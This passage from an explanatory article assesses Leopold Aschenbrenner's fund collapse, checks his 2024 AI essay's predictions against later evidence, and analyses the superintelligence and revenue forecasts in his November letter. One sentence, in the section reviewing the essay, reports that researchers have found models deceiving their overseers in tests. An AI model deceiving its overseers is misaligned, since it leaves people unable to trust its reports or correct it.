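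Damodaran also thinks that momentum may explain much of the fund's rise and fall. The fund owned what other investors were already buying and bet against what they were already selling. If Damodaran is right, some of the profit that admirers credit to the forecast came from following a trend. His argument shows that Aschenbrenner could have been right about the shares and still nearly lost the fund, but it doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was right about them.

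### The case that the collapse was a sign of a bubble

Cassidy, who writes for The New Yorker, interprets the same events using the work of Charles Kindleberger, a historian of financial crises who divided speculative bubbles into five stages. First, a real change, such as a new technology, gives investors a reason for optimism. Credit then feeds a boom, which becomes a mania as latecomers rush in. In the fourth stage, distress, some overextended investors get into trouble while others still expect prices to rise. Finally, everyone tries to sell.

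Cassidy thought AI was close to passing from mania to distress. In the week before his article, US share indices reached record highs and investors bought more call options than ever, although the Korean market had just crashed and Aschenbrenner had been forced to sell.

His economic argument is about who will pay for the AI buildout. Five large technology companies have $1.65 trillion of debts and other obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets. Some of the industry's sales are to customers that the sellers themselves finance. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a startup that spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for anything. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, which accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI sales in its latest fiscal year. Few businesses using AI have earned much from it, according to surveys.

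The worries about financing look more justified now. Anthropic has committed to buying about $900 billion of computing, according to 凤凰AI研究院, equal to 11 years of revenue at October's rate. But customers are paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing. It is not yet clear whether revenue will grow fast enough to cover the commitments.

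Kindleberger's stages are less useful for investors, because nobody knows how long each will last. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England warned of trouble if enthusiasm for AI faded (Goldman, 2025, *As AI bubble warnings mount*). Chip stocks then doubled in the first half of 2026. An investor who heeded the warning and started the year with a short position in chip stocks equal to their own equity would have lost everything by the end of June, a month before the crash.

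Cassidy's argument is also compatible with the technological forecast. Kindleberger's sequence begins with a real change, so AI shares could be in a bubble even if Aschenbrenner is right about AI.

### Aschenbrenner's explanation and The Economist's

Aschenbrenner says his errors came from things going faster than he had expected. That explanation fits some of them. AI investment is on course to pass $1 trillion a year early, and Chinese developers caught up sooner than the 2024 essay implied. It doesn't fit revenue. The essay forecast that a single large AI company would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October.

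It is also a poor explanation for July. If investors had concluded that AI was arriving early, the software companies he had bet against should have fallen, but they rose. He has been more critical of himself about the trading, admitting to an "arrogant West Coast attitude" toward skeptics on the East Coast. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the market humbled us."

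The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) describes the same division between the coasts, and reads his November letter as a summary of how far the views of Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged. The size of the gap shows in the share prices of some memory makers, which by his calculation are only one to two times next year's expected profit per share. If those profits lasted two years, the companies would earn back their entire market value. Other investors must therefore expect the profits to shrink very soon, as they did after earlier memory booms.

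The two sides also disagree about the price of computing. 晓静 reports that the fund expects computing rented at short notice to cost $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity used in 2029, while the market expects $1.66. Aschenbrenner thinks the price should reflect the value of the work a chip can do, not the cost of the hardware. So far the market has been closer. An H100 chip rented for $3.10 an hour on November 25, and traders on the prediction market Polymarket expected it to rent for $2.16 in December 2028.

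### How the 2024 essay has held up

The essay's predictions with dates attached are a much better test of Aschenbrenner's view of AI than his fund's returns. Dubach compared them with the evidence available on May 21, 2026, and found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on track. For most of the political predictions, the events had not happened or the opposite had happened.

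The essay was clearly right to suggest that models would improve greatly if they could spend longer thinking about a problem. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, a little over three months after the essay came out. The essay also predicted that models would master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two. The best score rose from about 60% to 94%.

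Some of the other successes are weaker. Dubach credits the essay with citing a forecast that the market for AI chips would reach $400 billion in 2027, but AMD made that forecast. AMD later reaffirmed it and predicted a $1 trillion market by 2030. Dubach also notes that several predictions were only months ahead of the consensus, and that someone who read specialist chip research could have pieced most of them together.

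The failed political predictions are easier to judge. The leading AI companies did not merge into a government project, Congress did not appropriate trillions of dollars, and the US loosened its controls on chip exports. Dubach argues that these predictions failed because Aschenbrenner tells one concrete story with dates instead of giving probabilities. That works for steady trends such as computing power but not for elections and alliances. Dubach also counts the essay's optimism about controlling AI among its worst misses, because researchers have since found models deceiving their overseers in tests.

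Two informal reviews reached similar conclusions, and Anthropic's Claude did much of the work on both. One, from March 2026, checked the essay's claims theme by theme against public evidence and called revenue the clearest miss. The other, for the essay's second anniversary, graded eight predictions and rated three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also listed what evidence would change each verdict.

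The table combines the three reviews and brings their verdicts up to date.

| Prediction in the 2024 essay | Verdict, March to June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year | on track | on track or faster |
| AI investment passes $1 trillion a year by 2027 | on track | likely a year early |
| One company reaches $100 billion of annualized AI revenue by mid-2026 | behind | missed |
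| Open-source models fade | wrong | still wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | open | open, but much closer |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | open | open, with little sign of it |
| Superintelligence | too early | too early |

The anniversary review left the prediction about AI researchers open because no AI had shown that it could do research from start to finish on its own. That reason is now much weaker. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that in October an internal model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refuted a famous assumption in computer science. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

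Mathematics may make the models look more capable than they are, because a computer can check a proof. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts. An AI researcher's job includes both work that a computer can check and work like Epoch AI's tasks, so these results don't settle the prediction, which has a year left.

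### What the November letter predicts

The letter predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*). Aschenbrenner says in a profile that 2027 will be the last year in which modern life still feels "a little normal" (Witt, 2026, *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.*).

| Date | Forecast |
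|---|---|
| June 2027 | Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development |
| November 2027 | the share reaches 95% |
| End of 2027 | automated AI researchers surpass people; leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue exceeds $1 trillion |
| 2028 | superintelligence arrives, and AI starts to speed up the building of chip factories and data centers |
| Later | about 400 companies in the S&P 500 have little value left |

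The forecast for 2027 starts from the growth rates in the 2024 essay, in which chips and algorithms each increase effective computing power about threefold a year. Aschenbrenner thinks AI is already helping algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before. If chips keep their old pace, overall progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast. METR, an independent AI evaluator, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, according to 晓静. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI's help with research.

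The letter's forecast for 2027 is about three years' worth of progress at the old pace, with a range of two to six. If chips provide half a year's worth, as they did before, algorithms must provide the other two and a half. They would have to improve five times as fast as they used to, which is about twice as fast as Aschenbrenner thinks they are improving now.

His evidence for a further speedup is mostly about how much work AI is doing. At Anthropic, AI agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and engineers produce more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. But the letter says that 50 times as much code may allow only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. It also calls the curve behind the 95% forecast a hypothesis, not a fit to data. 虎嗅网 adds that most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and that connecting data centers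 to the power grid takes time no matter how good the software is.

The current speedup therefore has fairly good support, including an outside estimate. A further speedup to three years of progress in one year is much more speculative, because it requires AI to get around the shortage of chips for experiments. The fund is betting that this same shortage will make computing more expensive.

### Can AI companies' revenue reach $1 trillion?

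Anthropic's $17 billion quarter is $68 billion at an annual rate. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Their combined $118 billion would have to grow about 8.5-fold to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, or 7.6-fold using Anthropic's higher October figure of $81 billion.

The letter links revenue to AI progress. Leading companies' revenue has grown about fourfold in a normal year of progress. Professional investors expect Anthropic's revenue to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027, which Aschenbrenner says allows for only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress. These figures are consistent, since $81 billion × 4^0.3 is $123 billion and $81 billion × 4^0.6 is $186 billion.

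| Progress by the end of 2027 | Growth in revenue | Combined revenue, starting from $118 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year | 1.5 to 2.3 times | $180 billion to $270 billion |
| 1 normal year | 4 times | $470 billion |
| 1.5 normal years | 8 times | $940 billion |
| 3 normal years | 64 times | $7.6 trillion |

On this model, $1 trillion requires only about half the progress the letter expects. Aschenbrenner's simple version of the model gives $6.3 trillion for three years of progress, or about $2 trillion after allowing for the time businesses take to adopt new tools, so his $1 trillion forecast is cautious by comparison.

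But in the model, progress is the only limit on revenue, and recent growth has been slower. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, it would reach about $500 billion by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion, where it has been for two months, the two companies' combined revenue would be about $550 billion. That would be extraordinary growth, but a little over half of what the letter predicts.

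The letter describes two ways AI companies could reach about $1 trillion in annual revenue. They could take in the equivalent of about 3% of the roughly $30 trillion that office workers worldwide earn each year, or 50,000 people could each use $20 million of Claude a year. Situational Awareness spends about $600,000 per employee. At that rate, 50,000 people would provide only $30 billion, and reaching $1 trillion would take about 1.7 million people. The first route is more believable, but ordinary companies would have to change how they work within 13 months.

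Aschenbrenner expects most S&P 500 companies to lose nearly all their value, which makes the AI revenue forecast harder to meet because large companies are among AI developers' best customers. Both forecasts can come true if the revenue arrives before the companies decline, or if new businesses replace them as customers.

The letter also contains some errors. The fact-checking site FourWeekMBA found that the letter puts Anthropic's cash at more than $200 billion, while the company reported $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30. Money from Anthropic's November listing may explain part of the gap.

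### How a correct forecast can lose money

*Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026) observes that being right about a technological revolution doesn't mean being right about the stocks powering it. Timing is one reason. For example, a call option that expires in early 2027 pays nothing if the stock doesn't rise above the strike price until 2028. Elon Musk mocked the fund after the letter appeared, but later wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and that the timing of investments matters enormously when growth is so turbulent.

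Investors can also pay too much for a stock, as those who bought SK Hynix at its peak did. A company's shares can fall while its profits grow quickly if buyers had paid for even faster growth.

Competition is the most interesting danger because Aschenbrenner argues in the letter that it threatens Nvidia. Much of Nvidia's value comes from its engineers' knowledge, its chip designs and CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. Aschenbrenner expects AI to design chips and rewrite software so well that rivals can match all three. He doubts that Nvidia can survive in its current form for more than a few years. He applies the same reasoning to Microsoft, Apple, the drugmaker Eli Lilly and the chip-equipment maker ASML, which he expects to lose most of their value.

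Suppose a chip company earns $10 a share every year and investors expect it to do so for 20 years. If they discount future profits by 10% a year, the share is worth about $85. Now suppose AI advances so fast that the profits double but last only three years, because AI then lets rivals make equally good chips. The share is worth about $50. An investor who bought at $85, correctly predicting that profits would double, would have lost more than 40%.

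Critics of the letter apply the same reasoning to Anthropic, which makes up about half the fund. If AI makes it easy to copy Nvidia's engineers, it should do the same for Anthropic's. Aschenbrenner replies that leading AI companies are like makers of jet engines, while the businesses that use their models are like airlines, which buy the same engines and lose their profits to competition. He says each new generation of models can do work that the last one couldn't, so the leader always has something new to sell. He also argues that AI research speeds up most at the company with the best AI, which would widen its lead.

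This reply works only if customers keep paying for the newest model. Cassidy cites a task that cost $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 3 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The models aren't equally capable, but many customers won't need the better one for routine work. *The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026) goes further, arguing that new models become commodities within months and that technological revolutions rarely enrich the people who start them. Gutenberg, for example, went broke, and the great railroad fortunes went to men who didn't build locomotives.

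Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the Swiss bank UBS warns that competition could push AI prices down faster than costs, Duprey reports. The letter puts Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at about 86%, so $100 of sales leaves $86 after computing costs. If customers used ten times as much AI but its price fell 90%, sales would still be $100. But if the computing cost per unit of work fell only 80%, total computing costs would rise from $14 to $28, leaving $72. The company would earn less even though AI use had grown tenfold, as a believer in fast progress might expect.

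According to 凤凰AI研究院, the investor Gavin Baker praised the letter but pointed out that the fund's three main bets, on Anthropic, memory chips and rented computing, all depend on there being only a few leading AI companies and on those companies being able to charge high prices. If those prices fall toward cost, the companies will have less money to spend on memory and computing, and all three bets could lose together even if AI improves on schedule.
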